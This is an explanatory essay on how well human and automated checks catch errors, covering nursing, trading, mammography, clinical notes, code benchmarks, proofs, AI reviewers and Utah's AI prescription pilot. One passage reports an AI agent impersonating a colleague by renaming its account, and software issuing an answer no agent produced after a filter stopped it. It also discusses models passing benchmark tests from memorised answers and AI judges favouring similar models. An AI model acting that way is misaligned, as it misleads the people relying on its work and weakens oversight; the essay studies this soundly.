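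The data on workload fit that explanation. On wards with six or more patients per nurse, the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high as on wards with five or fewer. If nurses on the quieter wards used a workaround for half of their doses, nurses on the busier wards would use one for about 85%. Nurses with more than two years' experience were no less likely to use workarounds than newer ones. A hospital that buys scanners because its nurses are short of time may find that they don't have time to use them properly.

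Faulty or missing equipment gives nurses further reasons to skip the scan. On the children's wards studied in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, the wristband printers often failed and other staff borrowed the laptops. Liquid medicines dripped onto their labels and made the barcodes unreadable. A hard stop that withheld every unscanned drug would have prevented nurses from giving children the correct medicine when its label was too stained to scan.

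Managers who ask nurses how common workarounds are may not get an accurate answer. In *I know I shouldn't but …*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) observed 91 shifts in two Australian hospitals. Some nurses denied using or tolerating workarounds that the researchers routinely saw. Others were torn because they regarded the same shortcut as both the mark of an expert nurse and an unsafe breach of policy.

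The scanner's records may not show them either. Debono and colleagues cite earlier observations of nurses who scanned a copy of the patient's barcode from a sticker or a sheet of paper. The computer records a successful scan, but nobody has confirmed who is in the bed. Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau (2025), in *Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit*, describe a target for each nurse to scan wristbands and labels at least 95% of the time, which a nurse could meet by scanning copied barcodes instead of wristbands.

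### Why people dismiss correct warnings

People tend to ignore warnings after too many have turned out to be wrong or unimportant, which is known as alert fatigue. It is hard to avoid when errors are rare, because even an accurate system can then produce more false alarms than correct warnings.

The checker in the earlier example catches 80% of errors. If two documents in a batch of 1,000 contain an error, it catches 1.6 errors on average and raises about 50 false alarms, so about 3% of its flags are right. A person who needs five minutes to look into each flag spends more than two and a half hours for every error she finds.

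She is also looking for rare errors again, because 97% of the flags are false alarms, and she has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. If she acts on a share *h* of the correct flags, she and the program together catch a share *sh* of the errors, where *s* is the program's sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 80% and an *h* of one half, they catch 40% of the errors.

Making the program less sensitive can therefore increase the number of errors that people correct. Under the signal detection model, raising this checker's threshold until its specificity reaches 99.5% reduces its sensitivity to about 46%. It then raises about six flags per 1,000 documents, and one in six is correct. If staff act on every correct flag at this setting, they fix more errors than they did with the noisier version, provided they acted on fewer than 58% of that version's correct flags (46 divided by 80).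 An organisation can find the better setting only if it measures how often people act on correct flags, a figure that the software's specification sheet will not include.

### 711 warnings about one order

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup Global Markets in London made a slip that set off hard stops, dismissible alerts and live monitoring within a quarter of an hour. The firm was part of the same group as the bank that made the Revlon payment. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gives enough detail to follow the order through each control.

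The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The screen had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,000, so this created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

The trader did check the size, but looked at only one field, which should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down that morning, a public holiday in Britain, so the software used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

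At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of banks, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings that a trader could dismiss. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and overrode them.

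The soft warnings applied to share orders above $50 million, orders above 30% of a share's usual daily trading and baskets above $100 million. The basket warning would have been the most useful because the basket was more than 4,000 times the limit. But the warning depended on the missing market data, so it displayed a message that the total could not be found.

The hard blocks applied to each stock's order separately and cancelled any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, which removed more than half of the basket by value. Another window then showed the total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

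| What happened to the orders | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Luck played some part in this. The trading system rejected the seven orders for missing data and closed markets, and it began selling the others in small pieces spread through the day. By the time the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10, the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares and one index of European shares had fallen by about 4%. The firm lost $48 million.

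People watching the live trading had a chance to stop it sooner. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not respond to 284 alerts about unusually large orders. It was busy answering clients who asked why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket.

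The trader noticed the error on a different screen, which showed the firm's overall market exposure. It should have shown a positive position of about $1.1 billion but showed a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. This check worked because it did not rely on the order form or its missing price.

Both regulators concluded that a hard block on the total value of the basket would have prevented the incident. The firm's New York desk had used one since 2013, but nobody had added it in London. The regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million, and the FCA also criticised the design of the warning window. One line with the correct total would have been easier to read and harder to misunderstand, whereas forcing the trader to scroll through 40 screens of warnings would have done little to help.

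Within two weeks of the incident, the firm added a basket limit of $4 billion and cut the limit for a single share order to $250 million. These limits would stop a repeat of the error, but the basket limit is still almost 70 times the size of the intended order. If a trader typed an extra zero and created a basket of $580 million, it would probably pass these hard blocks and trigger only warnings that the trader could dismiss. A lower limit would catch that slip but would also stop legitimate large trades, so hard blocks work best against errors far outside the normal range.

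### A second reader for mammograms

Because no simple limit separates a cancer from healthy tissue, many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, which takes a lot of their time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in Germany interpret hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer, during a shortage of radiologists.

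The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could take over some of that reading. It randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software estimated the risk of cancer for each examination in the AI group. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. The software also gave the radiologists decision support.

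A radiologist still read every examination, and the software determined which ones went to a second reader.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists in the AI group had 44% fewer readings to do, or about 1.1 per woman if the normal load is two.

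The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a woman has had a clear result and before her next screening. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at the screening, and others grew afterwards. Because standard screening already works fairly well, the researchers set out to show only that AI-supported reading was non-inferior, meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin they had fixed in advance.

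That margin was a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI support, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Because 18% is less than 20%, the AI-supported method passed. But the interval also includes no difference, so the trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. The margin is a judgement about what patients should accept in return for much less reading. At the standard rate, a 20% increase would mean 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

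The higher sensitivity is statistically significant, but its effect on patients is less clear. Sensitivity in the trial was the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI support, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have appeared before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped, but some might never have caused harm, and those unnecessary diagnoses would still raise the measured sensitivity.

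*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, takes the more favourable view. It interprets the detection of the additional cancers as a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most of them were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable evidence, but longer follow-up would be stronger, because small invasive cancers also vary in how fast they grow.

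Outside reviewers have been more cautious about the early results. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this difference was not statistically significant and that the trial's researchers reported it only as evidence that detection had not declined. The trial also tested one AI product in one country, and it did not measure whether fewer women died of breast cancer. A programme with different equipment or less experienced radiologists would need to check its own results.

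MASAI changed both who read each mammogram and what they saw, so its results cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The software's score may have made radiologists more alert to the high-risk images and less alert to the others. In a second Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any image above a set risk score went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading was superior to conventional reading.

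Some evidence suggests that the software misses different cancers than radiologists do, since it correctly classified about half of the interval cancers in earlier tests. But independent reading saves radiologists no work, whereas MASAI saved them nearly half of it by dropping most of the second readings.

### A language model checking clinicians' notes

Language models can check a person's work where no scanner or fixed rule covers it. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried this on a large scale. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as interns.

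Penda had already used computerised decision trees that reminded staff of national guidelines for some common conditions. Adherence to those guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, though Penda was also making other improvements. The decision trees could not cover the full range of patients' complaints, so in 2024 Penda gave clinicians a button to ask a language model for feedback. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits.

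*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version, AI Consult, which ran automatically. Each time a clinician finished a section of the patient's record, OpenAI's model GPT-4o reviewed it in the background. A green tick meant the model had found no concerns. A yellow bell offered advice that the clinician could open or ignore. A red warning covered the screen until the clinician acknowledged it, but she could then continue without changing anything.

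It took Penda a lot of work to decide when the check should run and what should trigger a red warning. Penda first intended to run it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised too many red warnings about incomplete patient histories. These warnings were not unreasonable, but the clinics had no time for the record-keeping needed to address them all, so Penda raised the threshold.

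The clinics then gave the tool to half of their clinicians, chosen effectively at random. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing who had used the tool. Diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool, and treatment errors were 13% less common. The reported figures imply that, without the tool, about 35% of visits contained a diagnostic error and about 55% a treatment error, so the tool prevented many errors but most still occurred.

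During the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many serious problems uncorrected as those without it, although Penda judged most of the red warnings to be sound. Managers then coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues, and the rate of uncorrected problems then fell substantially. Clinicians may also have learned from the warnings, as the share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

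Clinicians at Penda seem to have tolerated red warnings in 35% to 45% of visits because errors were so common that a warning was usually right. In a hospital where far fewer notes contained an error, the same model might cause alert fatigue because a larger share of its warnings would be false.

The study has two weaknesses. OpenAI paid for it, and several OpenAI employees were co-authors. The physicians also rated written records, which the tool was prompting clinicians to improve, so they may sometimes have mistaken a better note for better care. Ratings by language models showed a larger benefit than the physicians' ratings, which is a reason not to let one model grade another's help. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

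A later randomised trial used patients' health as its main measure. According to ReachMD, the trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, which is not a significant difference. The University of Birmingham, whose researchers ran the trial, says in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that the tool was safe and improved clinical decisions. Epocrates reports that experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 serious warnings to be safe and appropriate.

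The study was too small to rule out the possibility that better decisions help patients. Treatment failed for only about 200 of the 9,691 patients. Even if the tool prevented 16% of failures, a trial would need roughly 55,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting the effect, and more after accounting for each clinician treating many of them. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks whether or not the clinician makes an error, so any benefit may be concentrated in a few serious cases.

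Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits AI Consult with helping her and says she would have missed the defect on any other day. A single case cannot show how often this happens, but an average over thousands of visits for coughs and stomach aches could easily hide a case like this.

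### Looking for errors in published papers

Other researchers review scientific papers before publication. In 2025 Federico Bianchi, James Zou and colleagues built a checker on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. They restricted it to mistakes that can be verified objectively, such as a wrong formula, a miscalculation or a table that contradicts the text. The checker flagged an average of 3.8 possible mistakes per paper from the NeurIPS conference in 2021, and 5.9 in 2025.

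Human experts examined 316 of the flags and confirmed 263, or 83%. This measures how often the checker's flags are correct, but it cannot measure how many errors the checker misses, because nobody knows how many errors the papers contain.

SPOT, another project from 2025, is a benchmark of 83 papers containing 91 known errors, all serious enough to have led to a correction or a retraction. The best model in the original tests, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of its flags matched a known error. The 6% is probably too low, because a flag for a real error that nobody had reported counted as a false alarm.

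The two projects also looked for different kinds of error. A miscalculation is often a slip that a reader can confirm from the page, while recognising an error that leads to a retraction may require knowledge of how the experiment should have worked. Newer models would probably do better on both tests, but the difference still matters to a journal editor. The first checker would give her about six flags on a paper, one of them wrong. With the second, she would have to go through about 16 flags to find one known error, and she might well give up before reaching it.

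## Automated checks with no person behind them

An editor can ignore a wrong flag from a program. If nobody reads the flags, a false alarm blocks or alters correct work, and an error the program misses takes effect at once. How much this matters depends partly on whether the program applies an exact rule or makes an estimate.

An exact check applies a rule that gives a definite answer for any input, and the answer is correct if the rule and the data are correct. One example is looking up a case in a legal database. Another is a type checker, a program that reads code before it runs and confirms, for instance, that a function that takes a number never receives text.

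An estimating check deals with questions that no available rule settles, such as whether an argument is sound or a code change is safe. A language model judging another model's work is making an estimate, and it can be wrong about any item no matter how good its instructions are.

### What a look-up can prove

A legal citation can go through both kinds of check.

| Check | Kind | If the citation passes | Still unknown |
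|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the case | Exact | The case exists | What the court decided |
| Search the opinion for the quoted words | Exact | The words are in it | Whether they state the court's own view |
| Ask a language model whether the case supports the argument | Estimating | The model thinks it does | Whether the model is right |

A text search should have exposed the fabricated quotations in *Fletcher*, but probably not all of the brief's other misrepresentations. A lawyer could mislead the court by quoting a real opinion word for word, if the quoted sentence comes from the judge's summary of the losing side's argument.

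Exact checks can also raise false alarms. A look-up will flag a real case that is missing from the database, and a strict text search will flag a quotation in which the lawyer has properly marked an omission. But these errors are easy to diagnose, because anyone can see which rule triggered the flag.

### Tests that reject correct code

Exact checks are only as good as their rules, which people write. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies have used to compare their models. For each problem, a model receives a description of a fault in a real open-source project and the project's code, and writes a fix without seeing the tests that will be used to check it. A program then runs those tests and counts the fix as correct only if it passes all of them.

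OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests, descriptions or both, which made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass even with a correct fix.

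In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One problem asked for a change to a diagram-drawing tool, and its tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description did not mention. A programmer who solved the problem but gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description did not mention. One of these problems came from a code change that fixed three faults, but its description covered only one, so models fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two.

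OpenAI chose problems that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved all the others and had no inside knowledge would score about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that the best models had already reached.

Some models passed tests because they had already seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

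Before publishing the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems and remove the faulty ones, but at least 82 faulty problems remained. The later audit examined only problems that models had failed, so it was better suited to finding tests that reject correct code than tests that accept wrong code, which would mostly be among the problems that models had passed.

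OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement benchmark. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks also.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the strictest exact check. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and what has already been proved. A reader who trusts the kernel does not have to trust the proof's author, which is useful when the author is a language model.

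On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that each result took an average of about three hours of computing. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

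For the other 58%, readers have to rely on the model's argument and on whatever checking people have done. OpenAI acknowledges that results without a Lean proof may contain errors. Lean catches slips such as sign errors, because the faulty step would not follow from the one before it.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician intended. Suppose someone sets out to prove a theorem about prime numbers but mistakenly restricts the formal version to even primes greater than 2. No such numbers exist, so any claim about all of them is true, and Lean will accept the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), about an earlier set of OpenAI results, points out that a person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it is the question that matters.

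This still saves the reader a lot of work. A proof may run to a hundred pages and its statement to half a page, although the definitions behind the statement can also be long. But someone who misreads the statement has the same problem as the engineers who approved faulty tests, because the computer checks the proof against the statement as written, including any mistake in it. Lean also does not show that a result is new or important. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

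### One model reviewing another

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, so companies use a second model to review the first one's output. The second model adds less if it makes the same errors as the first, as is also true when one nurse checks another's work.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the wrong answers were equally tempting, they would agree by chance a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so using a reviewer model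 from a different company may help less than expected.

Comparing two models' answers catches fewer errors when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 four-option questions and get 100 wrong, and a program flags every question on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about ten questions and give the same wrong answer on about three, so the program will miss only about three of the first model's errors. Now suppose the second model still gets 100 questions wrong, but 50 of them are questions the first model also gets wrong, and on those it chooses the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The program then misses 30 errors, about nine times as many. It also raises fewer false alarms, 50 instead of 90, so the people running it might think it was working better.

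*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Both papers tested models that newer ones have since surpassed, so neither shows how similar the errors of today's best models are. The trend they describe is a reason to measure that similarity again before assuming that two models make independent errors.

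A reviewing model also has some advantages that these tests leave out. Recognising a mistake can be easier than avoiding it, and the reviewer may be able to run the code or open the source document. If it has evidence that the first model did not use, its errors should be less similar to the first model's.

Evidence of an error helps only if some part of the system acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems of several AI agents working together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the error.

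In one reported run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. An exact check of the recipient against the staff directory would have caught the wrong recipient at once.

Wang and colleagues relied on a language model to annotate the runs, so their percentages are estimates that need checking. They also studied only failures, which leaves out every run in which one agent corrected another. They got a firmer result from a simple text search. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter had shut down the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then delivered a final answer that no agent had produced. An automatic check that stops a process can cause a new error if nobody has specified what should happen next.

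### Catch rates in AI code review

Software companies already let one model approve another's code. Most published figures for how well this works come from companies that sell the tools, and the figures measure different things.

Greptile, which makes an AI code reviewer, tested five products in 2025 on 50 known bugs from open-source projects. The products caught between 6% and 82% of the bugs, and Greptile's own came first. That ranking deserves some suspicion, but the spread suggests that AI code review has no single catch rate.

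The figures for false alarms vary as widely. In 2025, Semgrep, a security company, had two AI coding agents look for vulnerabilities in 11 open-source web applications. Only 14% of one agent's reports and 18% of the other's described real vulnerabilities. Anthropic said in March 2026 that its engineers had marked fewer than 1% of its code reviewer's findings as incorrect. Newer models and a better-designed reviewer may explain much of the gap. But Semgrep's staff judged every report, whereas an engineer who thinks a comment is wrong may ignore it without marking it.

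None of these tests measures both rates for the same reviewer on the same code, and a company needs both before it lets a model approve changes alone. If the reviewer's comments go straight to the agent that wrote the code, with no engineer reading them, a false alarm may lead the agent to change working code and break it. Automatic tests would catch some of this damage, but only in the code they cover.

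### Whether the checker needs a checker

Naito objects to using AI to check AI because a probabilistic verifier can be wrong, so it needs to be verified too. If another model verifies it, that model also needs to be verified, and so on. Naito adds that a person who approves work because an unverified program passed it is certifying something nobody has reviewed.

Human checking also has to stop somewhere. A second radiologist may check the first, but no hospital keeps adding more indefinitely. Hospitals accept that their radiologists miss some cancers, and they try to find out how many. They can treat an automated check the same way if someone measures its error rate, which only requires checking a sample of its results.

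The size of the sample determines how much it can show. If a share *r* of the items that the program passes contain an error, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *r* of roughly

3/*n*.

Finding no errors in a sample of 300 items suggests an error rate below 1%, and finding none in 3,000 suggests a rate below 0.1%. This assumes that the reader recognises every error in the sample. If the reader catches only a share *s* of them, the limit for a sample of *n* items rises to 3/(*ns*), so a reader who misses half the errors can show only that the rate is below 2% with 300 items. The reader's catch rate has to be measured using planted errors or what later happened to the patients.

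A measured error rate applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. It may no longer hold after the supplier updates the model or users learn to fool it. It will be too low if errors cluster in rare cases that the sample left out.

Naito also objects that where errors do serious harm, the total number of failures matters, and it can rise with the volume of work even as the error rate falls. Better measurement does not resolve this objection. Whether the result is worse overall depends on the value of the extra work. Getting medicine to patients who would otherwise have gone without it may justify more errors, but an increase in patent applications of doubtful value hardly does.

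Naito's point about signatures is easier to address. An organisation can say openly that it takes responsibility for a tested process and that nobody read the individual item. A signature implying that somebody had read it would be false even if the machine checked very accurately.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays by itself when it finds nothing abnormal and passes all others to a radiologist. In MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, a radiologist still read every image.

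*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner and colleagues, 2023) tested the ChestLink software on old chest X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists decided which X-rays were abnormal, and the researchers compared these decisions with the software's and with the hospital radiologists' original reports.

| | ChestLink | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
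| Abnormal X-rays recognised, of 1,100 | 1,090 (99.1%) | 795 (72.3%) |
| Critically abnormal X-rays recognised, of 617 | 616 (99.8%) | 577 (93.5%) |

ChestLink did so well partly because it flagged almost every X-ray. It classified only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays as normal and would have sent the other 309 to a radiologist. It also classified ten abnormal X-rays as normal, including one that was critically abnormal. In total, it would have reported 130 X-rays by itself, or 8.5% of them all.

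The original reports may look worse than they were, since a radiologist can see an old scar and leave it out because it is irrelevant to the patient's complaint. The radiologists also had to read every X-ray, while ChestLink could hand over any that were doubtful. To decide whether the software should work alone, a hospital would want to know how many of the ten its own radiologists would have caught. Nearly three-quarters of the X-rays in this study were abnormal. In a clinic with healthier patients, more X-rays would be normal, so the software could save more work and a smaller share of the X-rays it cleared would be abnormal.

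### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah plans to remove doctors from some decisions in stages. A state office can suspend certain rules so that companies can test AI products. Under its 12-month agreement with the company Doctronic, an AI system handles renewals of existing prescriptions. A patient names the drug and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The system then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It covers 191 drugs, including psychiatric drugs and contraceptives, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It may not start treatments, change doses or renew controlled substances.

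Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out three phases:

- In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- In phase two, the prescription goes out first and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards.
- In phase three, clinicians review only a random sample.

Fierce Healthcare instead describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, which would leave most patients in that phase without any review. An earlier description, in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, had the physicians reviewing only the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs.

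In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This remained true in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), so the pilot has so far tested the AI only as an adviser.

In May, the state published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information for the rest. The system referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

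| | Physician saw no need for more | Physician wanted more information or agreed with the referral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI referred the case | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

If the physician was always right, the AI held back 193 of the 258 requests that needed a closer look, for a sensitivity of about 75% and a specificity of about 88%. These figures are less favorable than the 91% agreement, which mostly reflects how many renewals were routine.

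A second physician reviewed the recommendations that the first had questioned and usually disagreed with the first. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two was satisfied. By that more lenient standard, about 22 of the 65 were errors, and the sensitivity rises to about 90%. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as with each other. This is encouraging, but it is a low standard because the two doctors often disagreed.

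Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the physician may have had no way to know about it, so agreement between them would not reveal the error. An independent reviewer could interview some patients again without seeing the AI's notes.

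The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, and Doctronic rated its system's disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate risks at worst. Outside testers found vulnerabilities when they tried to misuse the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited. The published results also do not include how often doctors wrongly renew prescriptions without AI, so they cannot support the claim by Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz that the system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor".

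Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would reduce the 87 unnecessary referrals per 1,000 requests, but unless the system also got better at telling the cases apart, it would approve more of the 193 that physicians wanted to see. The results from May would then no longer describe the system in use. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, warned more broadly that vendors may change a tool considerably after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026).

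A newer Utah pilot, begun in October 2026, goes further in one respect, because the AI writes first prescriptions. It covers eight topical acne treatments. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, and those for the next 400 weekly, after the AI has sent them. Monthly checks of at least 10% follow.

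If reviewers find no harmful prescription among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients with none found, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. The company, Nolla Health, argues that the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. If so, that limit may be low enough. For the psychiatric drugs on Doctronic's list, 500 cases would be too few.

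## Deciding when a human check can be replaced

Suppose a company is considering a program to replace the people who check its documents. To decide, it needs to compare the yearly cost of each option, including the harm from missed errors.

### Adding up the cost of a check

Let *N* be the number of items in a year, *p* the prevalence of errors, *s* the sensitivity of the check and *c* its specificity. If a missed error does harm *H*, a false alarm costs *F* and checking one item costs *k*, the expected cost for the year is

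*Np*(1 − *s*)*H* + *N*(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*F* + *Nk* + *qD*.

The first three terms are the harm from missed errors, the cost of false alarms and the cost of checking. The last term covers shared faults, each of which makes many items wrong in a way the check does not detect. *q* is the yearly chance of such a fault, and *D* is the damage it causes. Shared faults need their own term because ordinary misses occur at a fairly steady rate, while a shared fault may not occur for years and then affect thousands of items.

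The figures for the human check have to describe what people really do. If a hospital requires independent double-checks but its nurses mostly do primed ones, it should use the catch rate for primed checks. Medical Protection (2025), an organisation that defends clinicians in legal disputes, questions the assumption that the person in the loop always gets it right, because in its own cases they sometimes did not. An ideal checker with twice as much time might catch more errors but would also cost about twice as much.

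### An illustrative case

A hypothetical company uses an AI system to write 100,000 documents a year. One in 100 contains an error, and each missed error causes $1,000 of harm. The comparison of the two checks below leaves out false alarms and shared faults for now.

| | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 1,000 | 700 | 850 |
| Harm from missed errors | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| Cost of checking | $500,000 ($5 an item) | $10,000 ($0.10 an item) |
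| Total | $800,000 | $160,000 |

The machine is $640,000 cheaper, but $490,000 of the saving comes from its low price and only $150,000 from its accuracy. At these prices, a machine that caught only 21% of errors would cost no more than the people. A company should distrust this comparison if the harm falls on its customers, who gain nothing from cheaper checking. Accuracy matters more when errors do more harm. At $10,000 per missed error, the machine would have to catch at least 65% of errors to match the people on cost.

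The company could also keep both checks. If people read everything the machine passed and still caught 70% of the errors, they would find 105 of the remaining 150, at a cost of $500,000. This pays only if a missed error does more than about $4,800 of harm. The break-even figure is probably higher, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and only about one in 660 of these documents would contain one.

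False alarms would have to be frequent or expensive to change the ranking. If each costs $100, the machine loses its $640,000 advantage only when it flags about 6.5% more of the correct documents than people do, which could happen with a poorly tuned program.

### A fault in thousands of documents

Now suppose the supplier updates the model that both writes and checks the documents, and one document in five then contains the same error. The checking program passes all the faulty documents. If nobody notices for a year, 20,000 bad documents cause $20 million of damage.

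If this has a 2% chance of happening in any year, the fault adds $400,000 to the machine's expected cost. The total of $560,000 is still below the $800,000 for people. At 5%, the fault adds $1 million, which raises the total to $1.16 million and makes people cheaper. The two checks cost the same at 3.2%.

The company has no good way to tell whether the yearly chance of such a fault is 2% or 5%. Even ten years without one would be compatible with a yearly chance of about 26%, by the same reasoning as the upper limit for a sample without errors. An expected cost is also a poor guide to whether the company could survive losing $20 million in one year. Limiting the damage is more practical than estimating the chance.

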